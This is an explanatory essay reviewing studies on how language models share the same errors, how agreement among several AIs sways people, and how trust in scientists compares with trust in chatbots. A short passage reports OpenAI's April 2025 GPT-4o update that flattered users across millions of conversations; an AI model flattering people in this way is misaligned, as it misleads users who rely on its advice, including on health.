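*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On a second public leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

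Random choice is a low standard, because people would also be drawn to a tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so their results do not show that models' mistakes are more alike than scientists'. These percentages are also not values of r, which depends on whether models get the same questions wrong, not on which wrong answer they choose.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best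 single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

Agreement among the models was still informative. They were right 91 per cent of the time when all nine agreed and 63 per cent when they did not. But someone who assumed their errors were independent would have expected about two mistakes in every 10,000 unanimous answers, and there were about 900.

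Groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on three sets of similar questions, or an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison somewhat favours people, because a majority of people also decided which answers counted as correct. The people were ordinary annotators, so the result doesn't give a value of r for scientists.

Newer studies have found similar patterns in other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two models typically correlated at about 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme values. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around its usual answer. Asking the same chatbot eleven times can therefore average out its random variation, but not the error in its usual answer.

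In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a layperson could not have known which one to believe.

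The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, programming and science, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest.

The evidence from creative writing is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They scored the responses for similarity in meaning, and the average between different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. Many of the models compared time to a river.

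Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody measured how similar people's answers would have been. They also found that responses to the same request often scored as highly similar even when they expressed different ideas. The original responses still passed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as those expressing different ideas, so the effect is smaller than it first appeared but doesn't disappear. Comparing time to a river isn't a mistake, though, so models' use of similar metaphors is only indirect evidence that they would make the same medical errors.

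### Where the shared mistakes come from

Kim and colleagues found that models' mistakes were more alike if the models came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were of similar size. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even after allowing for these features. If that pattern continues, better chatbots will be right more often, but their agreement will be a less reliable sign that they are right.

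Errors in the tests may explain part of this pattern. Both leaderboards use questions from a collection called MMLU, and Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6 per cent of its questions contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will be marked as making the same mistake.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had disclosed a connection. In Kohli's tests, two models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than two from different developers. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Telling the models to reason step by step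 made their errors more alike.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly why different chatbots give such similar answers, because developers disclose so little about training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use the same data sources, or train models on text generated by other models. On aspirin, a more innocent explanation is that the chatbots were all trained on the same guidelines. The scientist has read those guidelines too, so even the agreement between the scientist and the first chatbot is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. The man would probably learn more from a doctor who has his medical records than from a sixth chatbot.

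### Whether agreement persuades people

Telling people that scientists agree changes their idea of what scientists think much more than it changes their own beliefs. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) had 10,527 participants. Some read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, while a control group read a different message. Beforehand, 72 per cent of participants underestimated the agreement, and the average estimate was 12 percentage points too low.

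The message raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above about 68 per cent of the control group. It raised their own belief in climate change and its human causes by no more than 0.10 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above only about 54 per cent. It did not directly increase support for public action. Many participants probably accepted climate change already, leaving little room for their beliefs to change. The participants were also not representative of their countries, since 68 per cent had a university degree.

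The message was more effective among people who had less trust in climate scientists, which is surprising if people only listen to scientists they trust. But distrustful people also tended to start with lower estimates of how much the scientists agreed, so they had more to learn.

Agreement among AIs also persuades people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for panels of three.

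| Task | Switched to the AI majority: all three agreed | Switched to the AI majority: two against one | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: all three agreed | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People were much more likely to abandon their own answer when the AIs were unanimous, including when that answer was right. In panels of five, a single dissenting AI clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks but not in the income task. Because agreement arose from the cases rather than being randomly assigned, part of the difference may reflect which cases the AIs agreed on. Panels of three made people more accurate than a single AI did in two of the three tasks, but panels of five brought no clear improvement.

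Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, did control whether the AIs agreed. They had 127 people discuss factual claims and questions of value with three chatbots. On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three chatbots opposed them. When the chatbots switched to the opposing view one at a time, people ended up more confident than when only one dissented throughout. All three chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o, so their agreement was close to that of eleven copies of one judge. But some participants suspected that the chatbots were coordinating, and held on to their original view more firmly.

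The theoretical paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this kind of mistake correlation neglect, or treating sources as independent when they are not. Suppose each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, and both answers to a yes-or-no question seem equally likely at first. If three independent advisers agree, the chance that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93 per cent. If the three are copies of one adviser, the chance is still 70 per cent, so someone who mistakes them for independent advisers will be far too confident.

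*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, partly because people felt pressure to fit in. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found that people also became easier to persuade after watching another AI agent accept the argument, but an agent that remained unconvinced did not have this effect. A company could cheaply stage such an exchange. None of these experiments included a panel of scientists, so they don't show whether people give more weight to agreement among AI agents than to agreement among scientists.

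### One model, millions of answers

Many people now consult the same model, which changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a million people in similar health ask whether to take aspirin. If they ask thousands of doctors, 3 in every 100 of whom hold a mistaken view, about 30,000 people will get bad advice. If they all ask one chatbot that has a 3 per cent chance of being mistaken on this question, there is a 3 per cent chance that all of them will get bad advice, and otherwise none will.

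The average number of people misled is 30,000 in both cases, but a mistake that everyone receives is harder to notice. If a patient's doctor is mistaken, a neighbour's doctor may say something else. Two neighbours who use the same chatbot will get matching advice and may take this as confirmation. Real doctors are less independent than the example assumes, since many follow the same guidelines, and a chatbot can give different answers when questions are worded differently.

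When OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one doctor starts flattering patients, other doctors don't suddenly do the same, but the update introduced the same fault into millions of conversations within days, including some in which people asked about their health. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

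Using several models does not necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but anyone the models had wrongly ranked low would have had little chance of a fairer assessment from another employer.

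### One test and one repair

Uniformity also has advantages, because one test can cover every copy of a system and one repair can fix them all. Doctors change their advice more slowly. Mohak Gupta and colleagues estimated that nearly a third of Americans aged 60 or over without cardiovascular disease were still taking aspirin in 2021, three years after the large trials. A developer could change its chatbot's advice in a day, but it could not change the habits of people who had already followed the old advice that quickly.

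Waymo's driverless taxis illustrate both advantages. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over about 271 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 20,000 years to cover that distance.

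No individual driver could build up a record as informative as Waymo's. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about one injury crash every 264,000 miles, or one every 20 years for someone who drives about 13,000 miles a year. Even an average driver would have about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence that someone drives unusually well. Waymo can combine the experience of all its cars because they run much the same software.

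Independent figures also favour Waymo, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, examined about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

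A good average can also hide a weakness that all the cars share. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. When a few human drivers misread a construction zone, there is no reason to take everyone else off the road, and no practical way to do it. Waymo had reason to suspect every car in its fleet, and it could withdraw them all from freeways before the same mistake injured someone.

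A chatbot's developer could build a track record for the model by testing it on 10,000 varied questions about aspirin. If it got 3 per cent wrong, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point, compared with more than three points for a doctor with the same error rate on 100 questions. Every user of that version would benefit from the result, including a man who forgot to mention an old stomach ulcer, as long as the test included cases like his.

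But a car crash is easy to recognise, whereas someone has to decide whether each answer about aspirin is right. Developers often use another language model to grade the answers because doctors are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

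## Which findings about trust in scientists hold for AI

Researchers have studied trust in scientists for decades but trust in chatbots for only a few years, and what they learned about scientists may not apply to AI. A finding transfers if the same relation appears when the source is an AI, even if the overall level of trust differs. People could trust chatbots much less than scientists but judge both by the same qualities, or trust both equally for quite different reasons.

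Four findings about scientists now have at least a partial test on AI:

- People judge experts by their competence, integrity and benevolence.
- People who trust science in general are readier to trust particular technologies that come from it.
- People who know more about science trust it somewhat more.
- In the United States, people's politics predict how far they trust scientists.

All four findings concern the trust people give a source, whether or not it deserves that trust. Most of the data on AI come from 2023 to 2025, when people were rating weaker systems than the ones they use now.

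### Rating a chatbot and a scientist on the same scale

People rate scientists differently on different qualities. In the 68-country survey, they rated scientists' competence well above their honesty or concern for others. In Janet Yang's experiment, a story about a scientist's achievements raised only perceived competence.

Researchers in Germany used the Muenster inventory of paired adjectives to measure how people rate a chatbot. In October 2023 they asked 508 adults to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, correctly answered questions about the particles and their possible health risks. Half of them also saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor.

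The warning had no detectable effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed. Many people may not have noticed it, since 55 per cent of participants failed a check on what they had read about the data sources, but excluding those who failed made little difference. People's existing opinions of chatbots predicted their ratings much better than the warning did.

The second experiment, in February 2024, compared the chatbot with a scientist. The researchers showed 1,059 new participants the same text about sunscreen. Some read that it came from ChatAI, and others that it came from a human scientist answering questions online. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

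| | Chatbot | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the source | 5.11 | 5.64 |
| Credibility of the information | 4.96 | 5.38 |

Participants rated the scientist as both more trustworthy and more objective than the chatbot. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected the machine heuristic to make the chatbot seem more objective and therefore more trustworthy. The gap in trustworthiness is about half a standard deviation, so the average person who read the scientist's version gave a higher rating than roughly 69 per cent of those who read the chatbot's. Because the words were the same, the gap must come from what people believed about the source. The chatbot still scored well above the middle of the scale.

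Perceived objectivity accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers controlled for it, the scientist's advantage fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on a standardised scale for trustworthiness, and from 0.16 to almost zero for credibility. This doesn't establish that perceived objectivity caused the trust, because participants rated objectivity and trust in the same sitting, with similar pairs of adjectives, and the two ratings were so closely correlated that they may largely reflect one overall impression.

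The researchers also showed some participants the text gradually, with typing indicators, and showed others the text all at once. Both sources seemed more objective when the text appeared gradually, although the way text appears has no bearing on whether the advice is right.

These experiments can't settle whether the three qualities transfer to AI, because the researchers compared the sources on a single trustworthiness score. If the man with the aspirin thought a chatbot was brilliant but indifferent to him, and someone else thought it was kind but ignorant, both could give it the same score. Participants also read a conversation instead of having one, and most of them considered its subject fairly unimportant.

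### What "benevolence" means when the source is a machine

Benevolence scores for chatbots and scientists are comparable only if people understand the question the same way for both. To measure benevolence, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) asks people who use language models for health information whether the models are "interested in my well-being, not just their own interests". The wording comes from an older scale for judging technology that gives legal advice.

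The man could disagree with that statement because he thinks a chatbot isn't interested in anything, or that the company behind it wants his money. He could agree because he thinks a chatbot has no interests of its own to put first, or that its developer trained it to be helpful. Two people with the same beliefs about chatbots could therefore give opposite answers.

The Muenster inventory has a similar problem with integrity. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) turns the inventory's adjectives into questions about a human adviser who helps students choose courses. One of the integrity questions is how selfish the adviser was. This is a sensible question about a person, but a tool such as a thermometer would get a perfect score simply because it has no self-interest, without having any integrity.

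Some researchers avoid the difficulty by asking only about the human who uses the AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants use the inventory to judge a human expert, and benevolence means goodwill towards the person affected by the expert's actions. The inventory's words keep their ordinary meaning, but the results can't show how people judge a chatbot they consult on their own.

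There is some evidence that people feel the lack of goodwill when the source is a machine. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some survey respondents said they trusted human professionals more because AI lacks consciousness and empathy. But when the 199 participants in *The Decision to Verify* described their experience with a chatbot in their own words, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those seven counted it as a fault. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite being cheerful. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found no significant correlation between how much university students trusted ChatGPT and how human they thought it was.

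Warmth and human likeness aren't the same as goodwill, though. A blunt doctor may care more about a patient's interests than a charming one. A better test would give everyone the same answers from a chatbot but tell one group that a health charity had trained it to protect patients, and another that a company had trained it to keep people coming back. If only the second group doubted its benevolence, and both thought it equally competent, people would be distinguishing benevolence from competence, as they do for scientists. Researchers would still need to ask about the chatbot and its developer separately.

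The evidence that findings about trust in scientists also hold for AI is strongest for competence. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, making a chatbot more competent raised trust far more than making it warmer did. For integrity and benevolence, evidence is missing both on how highly people rate AI and on what those ratings mean.

### Trust in science as a predictor of trust in AI

People who trust science as a whole also tend to trust the technologies it produces. In 2013 Roberts and colleagues proposed a model in which people who think science improves their lives trust science more, and this trust makes them more willing to trust a technology such as biotechnology.

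*Trust in science, trust in ChatGPT?* (Schäfer, Kremer and colleagues) applies the model to AI as a source of scientific information. It uses the German Science Barometer, a national telephone survey of 1,037 people conducted from 22 to 24 August 2023. Respondents trusted science much more than they trusted "programs such as ChatGPT" that reproduce scientific content.

| | Trust | Undecided | Do not trust |
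|---|---|---|---|
| Science and research | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| ChatGPT and similar programs | 17% | 36% | 46% |

Among people aged 14 to 29, 46 per cent trusted such programs, compared with 10 to 17 per cent in the older age groups. Many of the sceptics saw some advantages. About half of all respondents liked the idea that AI could simplify complicated science, but more than 60 per cent worried about misinformation and about not knowing where its answers came from.

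Trust in ChatGPT was low, but people who trusted science more also trusted ChatGPT more, and the link was comparatively strong. Both results can be true at once. Suppose that 60 in every 100 people trust science, and that 25% of them (15 people) also trust a chatbot, compared with 10% of the other 40 (4 people). Only 19 in 100 would trust the chatbot, but those who trusted science would be two and a half times as likely as the others to trust it.

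Schäfer and colleagues also tested the opposite direction and found that trust in ChatGPT did not significantly predict trust in science. They describe trust in science as a gateway to trust in AI, which is reasonable, but one survey can't show which attitude people formed first. They also assume that a belief in the benefits of science affects trust in ChatGPT only through trust in science, but someone who simply likes new technology might hold all three attitudes. Their model, based on the answers of 677 respondents, fitted the data only moderately well.

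Later surveys have mostly confirmed that trust in AI is low, but they leave open whether it is still linked to trust in science. The University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* describes a survey of 1,548 people between 13 June and 10 July 2025. Sixty per cent had high trust in science, while almost half of those asked about AI considered it unreliable, or tended to, as a source on scientific subjects. The German barometer covered AI again in 2026 as part of a focus on health communication. Ronzheimer (2026), in *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2026*, reports that more and more people consult AI on medical questions, under a headline saying that they gladly ask it but place little trust in it. People's use of AI may therefore not match the trust they express in it.

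Two larger studies examined optimism about science, which is close to trust in science but not the same. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. They measured "trust in science" by asking only whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Optimism and support for developing AI were both scored on seven-point scales. After adjusting for factors such as education and experience with AI, each additional point of optimism was associated with 0.22 points more support, a difference of about 1.3 points between the most and least optimistic people. More optimistic people also worried less about AI's effects.

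Using surveys that began in 2024 or 2025, Flanders and Nungsari found that this kind of link varied a good deal between countries. In ten mostly secular countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United States, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science was about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good for humanity. The figure was 8 points in a second group of ten countries, which included Kenya, Malaysia and Peru.

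In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the estimated link between optimism about science and a favourable view of AI was slightly negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Yet 66 per cent of people there who gave an opinion thought AI was good for humanity, the highest share of the three groups, so optimism about science evidently isn't the only reason people view AI favourably. People who were comfortable with experts making decisions also tended to view AI favourably, as one would expect if deference to experts carries over to AI. But someone can think AI is good for humanity, perhaps because it helps doctors find new drugs, without believing what a chatbot tells them.

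Only the German study tested whether people who trust science more also have more trust in AI as a source of scientific information. It found that they did in Germany in 2023, and the broader studies make it likely that something similar holds in many other countries, though not all. If trust in AI comes from trust in science, people who lose faith in scientists will on average be less inclined to believe a chatbot. Some will still prefer a machine because they distrust people, like the man who suspected experts of looking down on him, but they were not typical in the German data.

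### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

The idea that people trust science more when they know more about it has modest support. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Science Barometer 2025* (2025), an online survey of 2,011 Germans from 4 to 18 July 2025, found that 72 per cent of people with a high level of formal education trusted science and research, compared with 49 per cent of those with a medium level and 37 per cent of those with a low one. But education is only a rough guide to knowledge, and it made very little difference in the 68-country survey. In the data that Schäfer and colleagues used, people who felt better informed about science trusted it only slightly more.

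By contrast, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Yet in four polls, between 64 and 74 per cent of people predicted that more knowledge would go with more interest in using AI, and all 36 insurance executives they asked would have aimed new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

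The first study compared 27 countries in an opinion survey from November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. In countries with more AI expertise, fewer people agreed, for example, that AI makes their lives easier. Average agreement with such statements was about six percentage points lower when a country's expertise score was twice as high, or about four points lower after adjusting for how developed the country was.

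The other studies tested individuals. The journal received the paper in May 2024, so most of the data in these studies were probably collected before then. In one, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI and then saw a report written by an early version of ChatGPT. They rated how much they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Students who got ten more questions right gave ratings about half a point lower on a five-point scale. In another study, people who scored worse on a different test reported using AI tools more often during the previous six months.

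Tully and colleagues explain this by comparing AI to a conjuring trick. People who don't understand how a chatbot can write a love poem may find it magical and want to use it, while those who do are less impressed. In two studies, people with lower scores found AI more magical, and this statistically accounted for some of their greater willingness to use it. They were not more confident in its abilities. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared it more, but were still keener to use it.

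The explanation implies that the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities. In the last study, 1,006 people chose between AI and a human for tasks of one kind or the other. Less knowledgeable people were more willing to use AI for tasks that seem to require distinctively human qualities, such as a sense of humour or emotion. More knowledgeable people were more willing to use it for tasks that seem to require only abilities such as logic or calculation.

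Careless answers could produce part of this pattern. People who click at random will do badly on a knowledge test and give middling answers about using AI. If attentive people mostly want a human for tasks that seem human and a machine for other tasks, careless people will look unusually keen on AI for the human-seeming tasks and unusually reluctant to use it for the others. In fact, 42 per cent of the undergraduates failed an attention check, but the result in that study stayed significant when Tully and colleagues excluded them. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the differences between countries.

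A more basic difficulty is that people may be willing to use AI without trusting it, for example to save time. When studies measure trust itself, people who know more about AI don't seem to trust it much more or less than others do. In the first sunscreen experiment, people who said they knew more about chatbots rated ChatAI as slightly more trustworthy, but the effect was below the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful one. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) found no significant link between AI literacy and trust among Chinese middle-school students, perhaps because the students overestimated how much they knew.

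So the finding about scientists doesn't hold for willingness to use AI, at least for tasks that seem to need a human touch, and nobody has established that it holds for trust. To answer his question about aspirin, the man needs to calculate his chance of a bleed and decide how much he would mind one, which seems more personal. Knowing more about AI might make him readier to leave the calculation to a chatbot but hesitant to leave it the decision.

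### Politics and the people who build AI

The Pew surveys show that Americans' trust in scientists divides along party lines, and the division is especially deep over climate science. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) looked for the same division over scientists who work on AI. They surveyed a national panel of US adults about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each survey had between about 1,500 and 1,700 respondents. The 13-item questionnaire covered credibility, prudence, bias, self-correction and benefit to society.

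The table shows some of the results on a five-point scale, where a higher score is always more favourable. For example, a low score for unintended consequences means people think the scientists' work causes many.

| | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
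| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Liberals' overall score minus conservatives' | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Variation in overall scores that ideology explains | 31% | 17% | 2% |

AI scientists got the lowest overall ratings. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to fears about unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored worst. But scientists in general also scored fairly low on that item, only 0.52 points above AI scientists. The gap was slightly larger for trustworthiness, at 0.59 points, and smaller for competence, at 0.26. Americans seem to doubt the motives and caution of AI scientists more than their skill, a more pronounced version of how people around the world see scientists.

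Ratings of AI scientists hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had used AI by 2025. Familiarity with AI evidently did not improve opinions of the scientists, at least within a year.

Political ideology was much less closely related to ratings of AI scientists than to ratings of the other scientists. Liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists differed by 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology and the news people followed together explained 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists but only 7 per cent for AI scientists in 2025. Conservatives were less supportive than liberals of federal funding for climate science and for science in general, but ideology did not predict support for funding AI research.

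These ratings are of the people who build AI, not of AI as a source. Someone can consider AI researchers reckless and still believe what a chatbot says about aspirin, just as people who dislike drug companies take their medicines. The public seems to separate the two. Euronews' *Künstliche Intelligenz überzeugt nicht* (August 2026) reports that people trust AI's developers even less than they trust AI.

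The little evidence on AI itself also shows no partisan divide like the one over scientists. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, neither Republicans nor Democrats differed significantly from other people in how much they worried about AI or supported its development, once the researchers controlled for other attitudes. In Molina and Sundar's study of content moderation, conservatives were more likely than others to trust the AI, although they usually trust scientists less. But Palm and colleagues asked about AI's effects on society, and Molina and Sundar studied moderation rather than scientific advice, so neither result shows whether Republicans and Democrats would respond differently to a chatbot's answer about vaccines or climate change.

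This conclusion could become outdated sooner than the others, because Walter and colleagues say only that AI has not been politicised yet, and their last ratings are from February 2025. People can learn from politicians and news outlets which side they are supposed to take, as many Americans have with climate science. We would need ratings from 2026, collected in the same way, to tell whether this has begun to happen with AI.

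### The four verdicts

The dates in the table are those of the main data on AI.

| Finding about scientists | Result for AI | Dates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge experts by competence, integrity and benevolence | Germans rated a chatbot below a scientist on the same scale, but the combined score does not separate the qualities | October 2023 and February 2024 | Holds for competence; untested for integrity and benevolence |
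| Trust in science predicts trust in technologies that come from it | Germans who trusted science more also trusted ChatGPT more as a source on science | August 2023 | Holds in Germany; likely in many other countries but not all |
| People who know more trust scientists somewhat more | People who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it | Late 2021 for the country comparison; probably before mid-2024 for most other studies | Fails for willingness to use AI; unsettled for trust |
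| Political views predict Americans' trust in scientists | Ideology explained very little of how Americans rated scientists who work on AI | February 2024 and February 2025 | Mostly fails for the people who build AI; untested for AI as a source of scientific advice |

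## Stated distrust and actual deference

Trust surveys record what people say about a source. Researchers who study trust in scientists care about the answers because they expect them to predict behavior. On this view, people judge a scientist to be competent and honest, come to trust her, and therefore take her advice, which is the order in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a research review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), warns that when the source is an AI, one stage often doesn't lead to the next. Some people say they trust a system but never use it, while others call AI untrustworthy and still change their minds on its advice.

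If many people follow AI advice while saying they distrust AI, then surveys underestimate how far the public defers to it.

### What people say and how often they use AI

AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026 for the data publisher USAFacts. Forty-nine per cent had little or no confidence that information from AI chatbots or AI search results was reliable. Fifty-two per cent expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade, and 14 per cent expected the opposite. Yet daily use of chatbots had risen from 6 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent, and daily use of AI search results from 7 to 15 per cent. Confidence in AI's information had risen somewhat along with use.

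Other polls find more use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on 5,119 adults, found that about a quarter used chatbots daily in February. The difference between the two polls is too large to be chance and probably comes from differences in their questions about use. beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?* quotes Census Bureau figures from June 2025, when 35 per cent of households used AI to find information and 14 per cent of people trusted the information it gave them.

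These totals could come from two separate groups, one that uses AI and one that distrusts it. Checking this requires asking the same people about both use and trust, as NORC did with 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust in its information | Not much or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 20% |
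| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 26% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 47% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 80% |

Most of the distrust came from people who never used AI. Multiplying the shares in the table gives about 30 in every 100 adults who neither used AI nor trusted it much, and about 21 who used it at least occasionally without trusting it much. So roughly a third of users drew on a source they said they had little trust in. This gap between stated distrust and actual use is much smaller than the national totals suggest.

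The pattern fits the usual assumption that trust in AI leads people to use it, but it would look the same if people came to trust AI by using it.

*Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025) reports answers that 10,035 US adults gave in 2024. Only 15.1 per cent said they would trust a diagnosis from AI at least as much as one from a human professional. People who had used a chatbot had 90 per cent higher odds of saying so. The other 85 per cent, who include those who answered "not sure", wouldn't necessarily ignore an AI's diagnosis. They were comparing AI with an expert, and someone can trust a chatbot less than their doctor and still do what it says.

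### Experiments from before 2025

Several early experiments used identical or closely matched advice and varied what people knew about its author. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured what people did when money was at stake, asking 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. A randomly chosen tenth received money based on their report, from 50 pence for a one to £3 for a six. Honest reports would average 3.5.

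Some participants first read advice to report honestly or to lie, written by either another participant or GPT-J, an early language model. People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already lying. Advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 when it came from the AI and 4.58 when it came from a person. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice to lie made no difference, with an average of 4.61.

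In the experiment, advice to lie changed people's conduct as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. Advice to be honest had no effect, whoever wrote it. People followed the advice that earned them more money, and someone who wants an excuse to lie doesn't need to get it from an authority. The human advisers were also strangers with no expertise. The experiment shows that an AI can influence people, but it is weak evidence that they defer to one.

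Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to ordinary advice in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*. In four studies, 3,308 Americans read text written by ChatGPT or, in two of the studies, by either ChatGPT or human experts. The topics included preparing for pandemics, giving up smoking and saving money. People who knew that an AI had written the advice rated its author as less competent than people who didn't know. They rated the advice itself no lower, and in the two studies on personal goals they were no less inclined to follow it. The researchers didn't check whether participants went on to save money or give up smoking.

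In the last of the four studies, 1,004 people rated two pieces of advice about fake news without knowing which came from an expert and which from ChatGPT. Half of them were then told. Those who learned they had liked the AI's advice became more willing to choose an AI adviser on another subject. In this study, experience with AI advice came before willingness to rely on it, which is the reverse of the usual order.

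The difference between what people said and what they did was clearer with medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same answers to patients' questions on subjects such as colonoscopy and acid reflux. Participants believed the answers came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. They rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved.

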